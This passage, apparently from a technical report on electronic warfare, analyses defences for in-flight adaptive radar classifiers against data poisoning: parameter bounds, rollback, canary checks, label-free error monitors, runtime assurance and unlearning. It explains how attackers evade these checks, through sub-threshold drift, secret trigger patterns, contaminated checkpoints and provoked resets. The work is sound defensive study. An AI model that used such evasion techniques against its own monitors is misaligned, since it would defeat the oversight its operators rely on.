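The certificates in the previous section assume a limit on the enemy's share of the data, but no such limit exists when a jammer learns about a single hostile radar. A parameter bound restricts which parameters may change, how fast, or how far from the validated baseline, and it applies even if the enemy supplies every observation. However, it controls only the size of a change, regardless of its cause, so it also restricts genuine learning.

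### Four kinds of bound

Engineers can freeze most of the model. Haigh suggests retraining only the last layer in flight, though for speed rather than security. The frozen layers turn raw signals into a list of features, and engineers add some hand-designed ones. The part that retrains could be the final SoftMax layer, which converts features into a probability for each class, or a separate method such as a support-vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes.

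Suppose the network computes 128 features and distinguishes 20 types of emitter. The final layer then has 2,580 parameters (128 × 20 weights and 20 offsets), out of perhaps a million in the whole network. An enemy can't corrupt the frozen layers, but freezing them doesn't limit the values of the other 2,580 parameters. If the weights for a missile-guidance radar and a civil radar changed places, the system would mistake each for the other.

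Experiments on images show that poisoning can still cause large errors in a mostly frozen model. TENT retrains only the scaling and shifting parameters in a network's normalisation layers, typically less than 1% of the total, yet poisoning more than tripled its error in Su and colleagues' tests. Freezing also limits what the system can learn. If the frozen layers produce the same features for a new radar mode as for an old one, retraining in flight cannot separate them.

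A step cap limits how far each update can move the parameters. The clipped rule in the one-number example is a step cap. With η = 0.1 and c = 1, no reading moves the estimate by more than 0.1. But with a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second, the estimate could still move by 100 in one second, so a cap per second may be more useful than a cap per observation. Neither cap limits the total distance if the attack continues. A step cap mainly gives a monitor or a person more time to notice the problem.

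Groups that train a shared model can cap the length of each participant's update, a defence called norm clipping. If ten aircraft send updates no longer than 1 and a central node averages them, one hostile aircraft can move the shared model by at most 0.1 per round. Over 100 rounds that adds up to 10, unless the honest updates pull the model back.

A penalty pulls the parameters towards the baseline at every update, just as the regularization in the previous section pulls them towards zero. If we measure every value from the baseline, so that θ(0) = 0, Bose and colleagues' rule for the one-number example is

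θ ← (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz,

where σ is the strength of the penalty. The estimate settles where the pull of the data balances the pull of the penalty. If the true value is μ and the attacker adds εr to the average reading, that point is

(μ + εr)/(1 + σ) = μ/(1 + σ) + εr/(1 + σ).

The first term on the right is honest adaptation, and the second is the displacement caused by the attacker. The penalty shrinks both by the same factor, halving them when σ = 1.

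A penalty reduces the worst-case error only when the genuine change is smaller than the displacement the attacker could cause. If the attacker can push in either direction, the largest average error is (εr + σ|μ|)/(1 + σ), a weighted average of the attacker's displacement, εr, and the genuine change, |μ|. With ε = 0.05 and r = 10, the displacement is 0.5. If nothing has really changed, a penalty of σ = 1 reduces the largest average error from 0.5 to 0.25. If the true value has moved to 20, the same penalty increases it from 0.5 to 10.25. For a radar that nobody has seen before, the genuine change is unlikely to be smaller than the attacker's displacement.

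Projection sets a hard limit. Whenever an update carries the parameters further than R from the baseline, the system moves them straight back to the edge of the permitted region:

θ ← θ(0) + R(θ − θ(0))/‖θ − θ(0)‖,

where ‖θ − θ(0)‖ is the straight-line distance between the current parameters and the baseline. With one parameter, the permitted region is the interval from θ(0) − R to θ(0) + R. With many, it is a ball. Inside it, projection has no effect, so it leaves small attacks untouched.

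The table compares three of these limits in the one-number example. The baseline is 0, η is 0.1, and honest readings have a standard deviation of 1.

| Limit | 5% of readings are hostile, 10 above a true value of 0 | Every reading is hostile, 10 above the current estimate | True value moves to 20, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error of 0.5 | Moves 1 per reading, without limit | Reaches 20 |
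| Step cap of 0.1 | Error of 0.08 | Moves 0.1 per reading, without limit | Reaches 20 slowly |
| Penalty, σ = 1 | Error of 0.25 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 |
| Projection, R = 5 | Error of 0.5 | Stops at 5 | Stops at 5 |

The main reason to use penalties and projection, shown in the third column, is that they still hold when the enemy supplies all the data, whereas screening and robust rules fail. Projection also allows a simple comparison with not adapting. If the true value lies D from the baseline, a model that never adapts has an error of D, while an adapting model kept within R of the baseline has an error of at most D + R, whatever the enemy sends.

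An estimate that stays at the edge of its permitted range is a useful warning that either the environment has changed more than the designers expected or someone is pushing the estimate there.

### The X-15 and its bounded gain

Aircraft engineers have worked with self-adjusting parameters since the 1950s, in a field called adaptive control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the field's goal as controlling uncertain systems in real time through adaptation and learning. Unlike research on poisoning, adaptive control has a long record of adaptation in real machines, including a fatal accident.

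The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that reached six times the speed of sound and flew above 350,000 feet. One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller that the US Air Force had commissioned in 1959. The controller adjusted its own gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. The aircraft needed a higher gain in thin air than in dense air. The controller raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a point engineers call the critical gain, and was designed to hold it there.

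The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well for most of its 65 flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the adaptive aircraft as superior to the other two X-15s for flights outside the atmosphere. The system's designers also didn't need accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The gain had a fixed maximum and minimum, but a value within those bounds could be safe at high altitude and unsafe lower down. During re-entry the air thickened quickly and the gain should have fallen from its maximum, but slack in the mechanical controls delayed the fall and left the gain above its critical value.

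On two flights the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and masked the small, fast oscillations that the adaptive control system used to set its gain, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The misleading inputs arose without an attacker, and the limits on the gain didn't prevent the error.

On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, electrical arcing from an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what followed. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin, and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

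Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. The accident also had several other causes, including an untested experiment, a confusing display, and ground controllers who kept reassuring the pilot despite signs of malfunction. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, but his workload was extremely high. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies this as the only aerospace accident, as of 2014, to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

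Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), simulated the flight in which the aircraft was lost, once with a reconstruction of the original controller and once with a new design. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft went out of control with the original controller but completed the manoeuvre with the new one.

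In the new controller, an extra term in the update rule pulls the adaptive parameters back when their combined size exceeds a set maximum. But Dydek and colleagues also gave the controller more measurements, a carefully designed fixed controller underneath, and a way to handle control surfaces that had reached their limits. They credit those features for the recovery, and the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of this bound. The 80% loss was also only one possible explanation of what the arcing did, and the simulation did not reproduce some known events, such as the recovery from the spin. Their claim that a modern controller would have completed every X-15 flight safely is stronger than this evidence supports.

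### How a small disturbance can cause a large drift

By the late 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that those proofs relied on unrealistic assumptions. The proofs required the designer to know basic features of the machine's dynamics exactly and did not account for persistent disturbances. Real machines have fast vibrations that no model includes, and some interference, such as the hum of mains electricity, is always present.

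A steady disturbance can make an adaptive controller's parameters drift. In the simplest case, a parameter k changes at a rate equal to a measured signal w multiplied by the control error e. Suppose the disturbance makes both oscillate together, so that w contains c sin(ωt) and e equals a sin(ωt). Each oscillation averages to zero, but their product doesn't, because sin² averages one half. The parameter therefore drifts by ac/2 per second on average. If a is 0.1 and c is 1, it moves by about 5 in 100 seconds.

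As the parameter grows, the controller reacts more strongly, until it excites the vibrations that the model left out and becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues found that commands at particular frequencies could cause this, as could disturbances at any frequency, including a constant one. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence.

Control engineers developed three main remedies, including the penalty and projection described above. The penalty, known as leakage, subtracts σk from the rate of change. With σ = 0.1, the drift in this example stops at 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Projection stops it at the limit the designer sets. The third remedy, a dead zone, suspends learning while the error is small enough to be just a disturbance. A dead zone of 0.1 stops the drift in this example entirely.

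Each remedy sacrifices some accuracy or requires advance knowledge. Leakage keeps pulling the parameter away from its correct value even when there is no disturbance. Projection requires a known range that contains the correct value, and a dead zone requires a known limit on the size of the disturbance. *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, a thesis comparing projection and dead zones, finds that a dead zone can perform better when designers know how large the disturbance could be but have only a rough idea of the parameters.

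A small step size doesn't guarantee safety in a system that acts on its surroundings, because slow adaptation can itself be unstable (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985). *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) identifies five kinds of instability, including parameter drift, and derives conditions under which a modified controller avoids them. The IEEE Control Systems Society's timeline of the field (2021) lists these modifications after Rohrs and colleagues' example, along with a proof that an adaptive system's behaviour remains bounded under bounded disturbances. The timeline also describes adaptive control as now widely used in industry.

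### Why an enemy is harder to handle than a disturbance

A proof that covers every disturbance up to a certain size also covers those an enemy chooses within that limit. The mathematics therefore applies to poisoning too, but it is much less useful there in practice.

A guarantee that an aircraft's motion will stay bounded only means that the motion will stay finite, and the bound may exceed what the airframe can withstand. Engineers can often rely on the worst case being rare when disturbances are natural, but an enemy will look for the worst case and repeat it.

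An enemy can also exploit a dead zone, which is designed to deal with noise. Suppose the receiver in the one-number example has a dead zone of 3, so it ignores any reading within 3 of its current estimate. When the estimate is correct, the receiver ignores nearly all the genuine readings, whose standard deviation is 1, but accepts every false reading that the enemy sends at 10 above the true value. If these false readings make up 5% of the data and the learning rate is small, the estimate settles about 1.8 too high, compared with 0.5 without the dead zone. Widening the dead zone beyond 10 would block the attack, but the receiver would then ignore any real change smaller than the new width.

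The source of the feedback matters even more. An aircraft's gyroscopes measure how it responds to the controls, and no opponent controls the air to mislead them. A jammer gets its feedback from an enemy radar, whose crew can change the radar's behaviour to mislead it. Adaptive control theory usually assumes that there are correct parameters to find and that disturbances obscure them, but a jammer's enemy can also change which parameters are correct.

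### Small parameter changes and large changes in behaviour

A bound on parameters is useful only if it also limits what the system does. Suppose a receiver tells two radars apart by whether a reading is above or below a threshold of 0. If their readings are −50 and 50, moving the threshold by 5 doesn't change either label. If they are −0.1 and 0.1, moving it by only 0.15 gives both radars the same label. Limiting the threshold's movement to 5 would therefore prevent errors for the first pair but not the second.

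In deep networks, it is even harder to predict how much the output will change from how far the parameters move. If ten layers each multiply their input by 1, raising every multiplier to 1.1 moves the parameters a total distance of 0.32 and makes the output 2.6 times as large. Moving a single multiplier by the same distance makes the output only 1.3 times as large. Large movements can also have no effect. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged.

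If engineers freeze everything except the final layer, they can calculate the relationship exactly. Let x be the list of features for a signal, including a constant one to account for the offsets, and let R limit the total movement of all the final layer's weights. The gap between any two classes' scores can then change by at most

√2 × R × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature list. The worst case moves the two classes' weights in opposite directions. If the features have length 1 and R is 0.5, a signal that the baseline classifies with a lead of more than 0.71 will keep its label, whatever the enemy sends.

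This certificate needs no assumption about ε, and engineers can check it on every recording before the mission. It has the usual drawback of preserving the baseline's mistakes along with its correct answers. It does not protect signals with a narrow lead, which are likely to include those from an unfamiliar radar. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of classes, so a class that the system adds in flight needs its own limit.

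Small parameter changes are particularly dangerous when they affect how the model responds to a secret marker, because unpoisoned data does little to correct them. If one feature is active only when a signal contains a pulse pattern chosen by the enemy, an attacker can change that feature's weight a little at a time. Suppose the model normally classifies a radar as hostile by a margin of 0.4, and the pattern gives the feature a value of 0.8. Moving one class's weight by slightly more than 0.5 then changes the classification. Norm clipping would slow this without stopping it, while a penalty would gradually undo the change once the poisoning ended.

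Work on test-time adaptation gives only indirect evidence about limits on parameter movement in larger models. CoTTA's random restoration acts much like a penalty on distance from the baseline. If each parameter has probability p of returning to its baseline value after an update, the average distance is multiplied by 1 − p. But Su and colleagues added restoration to a system that already had several other defences, and Nguyen and Nguyen attacked CoTTA as a whole, so neither test isolated the effect of limiting distance.

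### Limiting changes in the answers instead

Designers can also limit changes in behaviour directly. As in Reject on Negative Impact, the system carries a reference set of trusted recordings, but it compares the adapted model's answers on them with the baseline model's. If more than, say, 1% of the answers differ, the system rejects the update. This works for any type of model and allows any parameter change, however large, that doesn't affect those answers.

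The test has to compare each updated model with the baseline rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, 100 updates that each change 0.5% of the answers could all pass and together change half of them.

The check takes little computation when the layers are frozen, because engineers can calculate the features of the reference recordings in advance. Testing 1,000 recordings with the 128-feature model above then takes about 2.6 million multiplications, which a modest processor could do every second.

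A limit on outputs lets the system learn about new radars while preserving its answers on known ones, but it constrains behaviour only on the recordings in the reference set. If an update changes none of the system's labels for 1,000 randomly chosen recordings, we can be 95% confident that it would change the labels of fewer than about 0.3% of similar signals. That calculation doesn't hold if the system has repeatedly used the same recordings to decide which updates to keep. It also doesn't cover signals that an enemy has designed. An attack triggered only by a secret pulse pattern would pass the test unless the reference set happened to include that pattern.

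Limits on parameters cover every possible signal but often loosely, while limits on outputs are precise but cover only the signals that engineers thought to include. A system with a small retrainable layer could easily use both. Neither would give much protection if an adversary taught the system to misclassify a radar that is missing from the reference set and that the baseline classifies by only a small margin.

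### Choosing R before a mission

To choose R, engineers need to know how far the parameters must move for useful learning and how much movement could do serious harm. They can estimate the first by leaving some known radars out of the training data. The system then learns each one from clean recordings, and the engineers measure how far the parameters move before it recognises the radar reliably.

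Testers can estimate the harm without simulating a poisoning attack by searching directly for the most damaging parameters within each distance of the baseline. This test is harsher than a simulated attack because a real enemy can reach only the parameters that the update rule can produce. In a deep network, the search may miss the worst case. If only one layer can be retrained, the score-gap formula gives a guaranteed limit to compare with the search result.

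Suppose nine out of ten withheld radars require a movement of 0.4 or less, and harm stays tolerable up to 0.6. Then R = 0.5 is a reasonable choice. If most radars require 0.8, no single value of R is both useful and safe, and the designers must accept less learning or rely on another safeguard, such as human approval.

Separate limits for different classes may work better than a single R. Engineers could freeze the final-layer weights for the most dangerous known radars and let only the weights for new emitters change. If a new emitter's weights start at zero and their length can't exceed 0.5, its score can't exceed 0.5 on features of length 1, so it can't displace a known radar that scores higher. An enemy could still train the system to classify a new missile-guidance radar as harmless, but couldn't make it stop recognizing an old one that scores above 0.5.

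The withheld radars may be a poor guide to the modes an enemy reserves for wartime, and the X-15 shows how limits chosen in testing can fail in use. Its engineers had a ground simulator with a full-size working copy of the control system. Late in development, they needed a filter to stop the tail from resonating, but the filter's delay caused new oscillations. They found an acceptable compromise only by lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain. In flight, the gain still exceeded its critical value because the safe range changed with air density faster than the system could follow. Similarly, an R that is safe against one set of emitters could be too large against another, so testers would have to repeat both measurements across many environments.

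The X-15 reports describe how engineers set limits on an adapting parameter and what happened when the aircraft flew with those limits. Haigh's slides on electronic warfare list learning rate and stability among the properties developers should assess, but they give no numerical limit on how far the retrained layer's parameters may move and describe no programme that has tested one.

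## Returning to a validated baseline

A parameter bound limits how far poisoned data can move a model but does not reverse the movement it allows. Rollback does, by restoring an earlier version and discarding what the system has learned since. It does not require a limit on the enemy's share of the data, because nothing the enemy sends during the mission can alter a copy that engineers secured beforehand. However, rollback discards true lessons along with false ones, so its value depends heavily on timing.

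### What the system saves and restores

Before the mission, engineers store the validated baseline in memory that the update rule cannot write to. During the mission, the system can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the adapted model at particular moments. Storage is rarely a problem. The 2,580-parameter final layer from the previous section takes about 10 kilobytes, so saving it every second for ten hours would take less than 400 megabytes.

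When a clock, an alarm or a crew member triggers the return, the system replaces the current parameters with saved ones. It must also restore saved values for everything else that adapts, such as normalisation statistics, success estimates for each countermeasure, and the centre of any screening filter. In the one-number example, suppose the filter accepts readings within 10 of its centre, and poisoning has moved both that centre and the estimate from 0 to 20. If the system resets only the estimate, the filter will keep rejecting honest readings near 0 and accepting the enemy's, and the estimate will move back to 20.

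The system must then either discard the data it has collected since the saved version or learn from it again. Learning from all of it repeats the poisoning. With η = 0.05, replaying 100 readings restores 99% of the displacement. Leaving out suspicious observations helps only if the system can find nearly all the poisoned ones. In experiments described in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, and the harm remained even when the defenders identified 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained the model without them. In flight, it is probably safer to keep the data for analysts than to learn from it again.

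### Resetting on a schedule

The simplest method is to reset on a fixed schedule. In the one-number example, an estimate that starts at the baseline covers a fraction 1 − (1−η)^N of the distance to its final value in N readings. With η = 0.05 and a reset every 10 readings, that fraction is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An attacker who could eventually shift the estimate by 0.5 can therefore shift it by only about 0.2 before each reset. But resets also limit legitimate learning to the same fraction, so if the true value has moved to 20, the estimate reaches only about 8.

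The table shows how far the estimate gets from a baseline of 0 before each reset.

| Reset interval | 5% of readings are hostile, 10 above a true value of 0 | Every reading is hostile, 10 above the current estimate | True value moves to 20, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readings | 0.2 | 5 | 8.0 |
| 20 readings | 0.32 | 10 | 12.8 |
| 100 readings | 0.5 | 50 | 19.9 |
| Never | 0.5 | No limit | 20 |

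Against an enemy who supplies every reading, resetting every 10 readings gives the same limit as projection with R = 5. But the two methods treat small, genuine changes differently. If the true value moves to 2, projection lets the estimate settle there, while the resets return it to 0 each time it reaches 0.8.

Scheduled resets work surprisingly well in ordinary test-time adaptation. A model that adapts without labels learns from its own guesses, so its mistakes can accumulate until it assigns almost everything to a few categories, a failure called collapse. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) studied this failure in *RDumb*, using streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of degradation gradually gave way to another. Their own method reset the model to its original parameters after every 1,000 updates.

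At the middle of three difficulty levels, a model that never adapted classified 17.3% of the images correctly. TENT scored 1.4%. ETA, which uses nearly the same learning rule as RDumb but never resets, scored 1.1%. Adding a penalty on distance from the original parameters raised ETA's score to 35.4%, while RDumb scored 38.9%. With a different type of network, ETA with the penalty scored 38.5%, which was worse than not adapting (42.0%), while RDumb scored 50.2%.

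These results concern natural drift, with no attacker. The reset interval also doesn't transfer to a jammer. Each update used 64 images, so the model processed 64,000 images between resets. A radar sending 1,000 pulses a second would take about a minute to supply that many observations, which may be longer than the aircraft has to respond.

### Alarms and partial resets

A fixed schedule resets a model even when it is working well, and may leave a failing one in use until the next reset. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy immediately after RDumb's resets, and argues that one interval is unlikely to suit every case.

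*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) replaces scheduled resets with resets triggered by the model's predictions. The system measures how heavily each batch's predictions concentrate on a few categories, and resets part of the network when that concentration rises above its long-run average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, because earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt those layers first, and resets more layers the further the concentration exceeds its average. A penalty then pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier conditions back towards their accumulated values.

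On the hardest level of Press and colleagues' benchmark, an adaptation method called ROID had an accuracy of 12.5% on its own, 15.4% with scheduled resets and 22.2% with Lim and colleagues' method. On the easiest level, the scores were much closer, at 49.9%, 49.7% and 51.4%. Lim and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using one version of the hardest stream. Accuracy fell from 21.4% with the complete method to 17.2% when they replaced the alarm with a fixed interval, and to 16.0% when they reset every layer instead of some. In another test, where each kind of degradation lasted for a random time, scheduled resets reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%.

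This is good evidence that selective resets work under natural drift, but it doesn't show how they perform against an enemy who knows what sets off the alarm. A jammer that retrains only its last layer also has no choice of which layers to reset. It could instead restore the weights for one class of emitter, for example if it had begun to misclassify trusted recordings of that class, and keep what it had learned about the others.

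CoTTA uses a gentler partial reset, restoring a random 0.1% of the parameters at every step. In the one-number example with η = 0.05, a 0.1% chance of returning to the baseline after each reading would leave about 98% of the average displacement. CoTTA scored 7.7% on the middle level of Press and colleagues' benchmark, well below the model that never adapted.

### How a system can tell that it has gone wrong

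An alarm should trigger when adaptation makes the model less accurate rather than whenever its parameters change, since useful learning changes them too. The correct classifications aren't available in flight, so engineers can either test the model on examples with known answers or estimate its error from its own outputs.

#### Canary examples

A canary example is a trusted recording with a known answer, which the system classifies at intervals without learning from it. The reference recordings that the previous section proposed for vetting updates could also serve as canaries. Because the recordings never change, the test stays equally difficult. If the baseline classified 190 of 200 canaries correctly and the adapted model classifies only 170, the adaptation caused the difference.

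The canary set must be large enough to reveal uncommon faults. If poisoning changes the answers for 1% of ordinary signals, 200 randomly chosen canaries will miss the change about 13% of the time, while 1,000 will almost never miss it. A set of any size will still miss faults tied to a secret marker or to a radar that nobody has recorded.

Canaries can also raise false alarms. Suppose a receiver overheats and begins to measure every frequency slightly too high. A system that correctly adapts to this will do better on live signals but worse on canaries recorded before the fault. A friendly aircraft could avoid this problem by transmitting a known signal at unannounced times as a live canary, which would pass through the same overheated receiver. But transmitting can reveal the aircraft's position, and an enemy who recognised the test signal could design an attack that did not change how the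 system handles it.

#### Monitoring error without labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues developed a statistical alarm for models that adapt without labels in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). The alarm extends a method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). That method needs the correct answers for live data. The alarm instead uses the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest probability the model assigns to any category.

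The monitor uses 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment. After each update, the adapted model classifies these examples again, and the monitor chooses the uncertainty threshold that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The monitor then measures the share of live inputs on which the adapted model's uncertainty exceeds that threshold, and subtracts the share of the original examples on which the unadapted model was uncertain but right. The result is an estimated minimum for the live error rate.

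Suppose 30% of live signals exceed the threshold, and the original model was uncertain but right on 4% of the labelled examples. The monitor then estimates that the system is misclassifying at least about 26% of live signals. If the original error rate was 10% and the designers tolerate an increase of five percentage points, the alarm sounds once there is enough data to rule out chance.

This calculation assumes that correct but uncertain answers do not become much more common in live use. More exactly, their average share in live use must not exceed their original share plus the share of live answers that are confident but wrong. Schirmer and colleagues found that this condition nearly always held in their tests, but checking it requires labelled live data.

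The monitor detected severe image degradation within 25 steps for all but one kind of adaptation method tested. It also detected a collapse caused deliberately by setting TENT's learning rate too high, and it raised no alarm when the error stayed within the limit. It failed under severe degradation with methods that adapt only the last layer, which is the part Haigh suggests retraining in flight. Those methods rescale the last layer, which made the model's uncertainty similar for right and wrong answers. Measuring how far each image's features lay from the nearest category's typical features worked better.

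The mathematical guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm, which Schirmer and colleagues capped at 20% over the whole deployment. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect an attack. If poisoning makes the model misclassify 30% of signals with high confidence, the estimated minimum error can stay near zero. Nguyen and Nguyen found that the model was less uncertain about their hostile images than about ordinary ones, so an attacker can plausibly cause such confident mistakes.

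The monitor also tracks the average error since the start of deployment, so it reacts slowly to an attack that comes late. Suppose the error is 10% for 900 signals and then jumps to 60%. Even with every correct answer available, the monitor would need more than 100 further signals before the average passed 15%. After 9,000 signals at 10%, it would need more than 1,000. Averaging only recent signals would shorten the delay but would require a different guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm, as it would for an aircraft under attack.

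### How an enemy can get around rollback

An enemy who knows or guesses the alarm threshold can stay just below it. Suppose the system in the one-number example resets whenever its estimate is more than 3 away from the baseline. An enemy who supplies every reading can keep sending 2.9 to hold the estimate near that value for the rest of the mission. But if the true value changes to 20, the system resets after every fourth reading and never learns the change. An alarm that responds only to recent movement has the same weakness as a step cap, because small steps add up.

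A gradual attack can also contaminate the checkpoints. If the system saves a checkpoint every 100 observations, poisoning begins at observation 250 and the alarm sounds at observation 620, the latest checkpoint was saved 350 observations after the poisoning began. The last clean checkpoint is from observation 200, but the system doesn't know when the attack began. It could run the canaries on each old checkpoint, though this helps only if they reveal the fault. The validated baseline is the only version certain to predate all poisoning during the mission, but restoring it discards everything the system has learned since take-off.

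Attacks on a few chosen inputs may never trigger the alarm. Lim and colleagues' alarm is triggered when predictions concentrate on a few categories, but Nguyen and Nguyen's attack barely changes the mix of predictions. By a standard statistical measure, it shifted the mix less than a fifth as much as an older attack that targets whole categories. Even a perfect alarm could be too late, because the attack takes effect in the same batch that contains the hostile images. A reset before the next batch protects later decisions but cannot reverse a decision the system has already acted on.

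The enemy could also provoke resets. If he can set off the alarm every 10 readings, legitimate adaptation in the one-number example never gets past 40%. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes a related attack on systems that must delete people's data on request. The attacker supplies data that takes extensive retraining to remove, which slows the system much like a denial-of-service attack. Lim and colleagues found that some unnecessary resets improved accuracy under natural drift, but they did not test against an opponent who chose the timing.

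An enemy who provokes resets can't make the model permanently worse than its validated baseline, but the baseline may perform poorly in new conditions. In Press and colleagues' middle test, a system forced back to its baseline would have lost more than half of its accuracy. Limiting resets prevents the enemy from repeatedly erasing what the system has learned, but once the limit is reached, the system must either keep learning from suspect data or stop adapting.

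Resetting also leaves the update rule unchanged, so an enemy who sends the same signals again will get the same result. The system therefore needs to behave differently after a reset, for example by refusing to learn from the emitter that preceded the alarm. But if that emitter is a genuine new radar, the system can't adapt to it as it was designed to.

### Switching to a verified backup

Runtime assurance prevents a faulty model from acting, without repairing it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a learned model running in parallel with a less capable but more dependable one. A decision module chooses which output to use at each moment. Control engineers developed this arrangement, known as Simplex, in the 1990s so they could use a new controller without proving that it was always safe.

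The decision module can check whether the current situation was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. According to the guidebook, adding a monitor and a backup creates new ways to fail. Testers must confirm that the monitor detects unreliable outputs in time, that the system can switch to the backup and back again, that the backup can do the job, and that the parts don't interact harmfully. If the backup is a person, testers must also consider fatigue and response time, as the X-15 accident illustrates.

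#### What flight tests show

The best-established example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which predicts an aircraft's flight path and takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to NASA slides from about 2020, the US Air Force installed one in its F-16s in 2014–15 and in its F-35s in late 2019, and the system had saved nine lives. These automatic takeovers happened in the field, but the system was monitoring human pilots rather than learned models.

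Tests with learned controllers are more recent. AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. An Edwards Air Force Base news release calls this the first use of machine-learning autonomy in flight-critical systems. The aviation news outlet The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety system, proven in the late 1990s, monitored more than 200 limits.

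*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested neural-network controllers on drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft. Runtime assurance enforced limits on the drones' position and velocity, and the system coped with real-world disturbances.

These tests show that engineers can fly a learned controller inside a protective envelope, but not how well the envelope would work if an enemy were changing the controller during the flight. In principle it should still work, because the monitor checks each command regardless of how the controller produced it. Hobbs (2023), of the Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes runtime assurance partly because continued learning can make a neural controller difficult or impossible to certify under US military airworthiness criteria. The proposed filter passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe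 ones as little as possible.

#### Why collision limits are easier than target identification

A collision monitor can measure the quantities that determine when it must intervene. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 200 metres a second and can accelerate upwards at 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity. Stopping the descent takes 200²/(2 × 40) = 500 metres. If the monitor takes a second to react, the aircraft falls another 200 metres, so the monitor must intervene at least 700 metres above flat ground. This calculation doesn't depend on why the learned controller put the aircraft into a descent. The backup manoeuvre, pulling up, is also well understood.

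No instrument can detect that a jammer has misclassified a missile-guidance radar as a civil one. A monitor that could reliably detect the error would be a better classifier, so the aircraft could use it instead. The aircraft could return to the validated baseline, but that version has not been trained on radars first encountered during the mission. There may also be no safe default action, because failing to jam a hostile radar can be as dangerous as jamming the wrong one.

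Another problem is that the guidebook's test for unfamiliar inputs would flag nearly every new radar and hand control to the backup when in-mission adaptation is most needed. If the monitor learns in flight so that it can recognise new radars as familiar, an enemy can poison it too.

Runtime assurance could still enforce some limits on a jammer. A fixed filter could forbid transmission on frequencies that friendly aircraft use for navigation and communication, cap the power, or stop the equipment from overheating. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an architecture meant to keep any remaining surprises in a learned component from affecting safety. These limits would prevent some serious accidents, but the system could still choose a useless countermeasure on a permitted frequency.

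### Removing poison from a trained model

If the system could identify exactly which observations were poisoned, it could in principle remove their influence and keep everything else it had learned. Machine unlearning methods are designed to do this without retraining the model from scratch. Most practical methods adjust the existing model, for example by training it further on clean data or reversing the updates caused by the unwanted examples.

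*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. The test was easier than the task would be in practice because it identified every poisoned example and allowed up to 10% of the computing effort of the original training. No method removed every type of poisoning as well as retraining did.

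When 2.5% of the images were poisoned to cause general errors, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69.6%. Further training on clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining. But the same method typically failed to remove attacks aimed at particular inputs, even though the model's overall accuracy remained competitive, so a recovery in accuracy doesn't show that a hidden fault is gone. Cong and colleagues also found that clean data repaired general damage in a model using test-time adaptation.

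Retraining only the last few layers from scratch reached only 43.3% accuracy in the test of general errors. It should work better if engineers froze all the earlier layers before the mission, because then only the last layers could contain poison from the mission. But discarding everything in those layers would then be a full reset.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poisoned data are hard to remove. Poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so reversing their effects takes more updates. They also seem to move the model in directions that clean data barely affects. The supporting experiments used simple linear models, which are closer to a retrained last layer than to a whole network.

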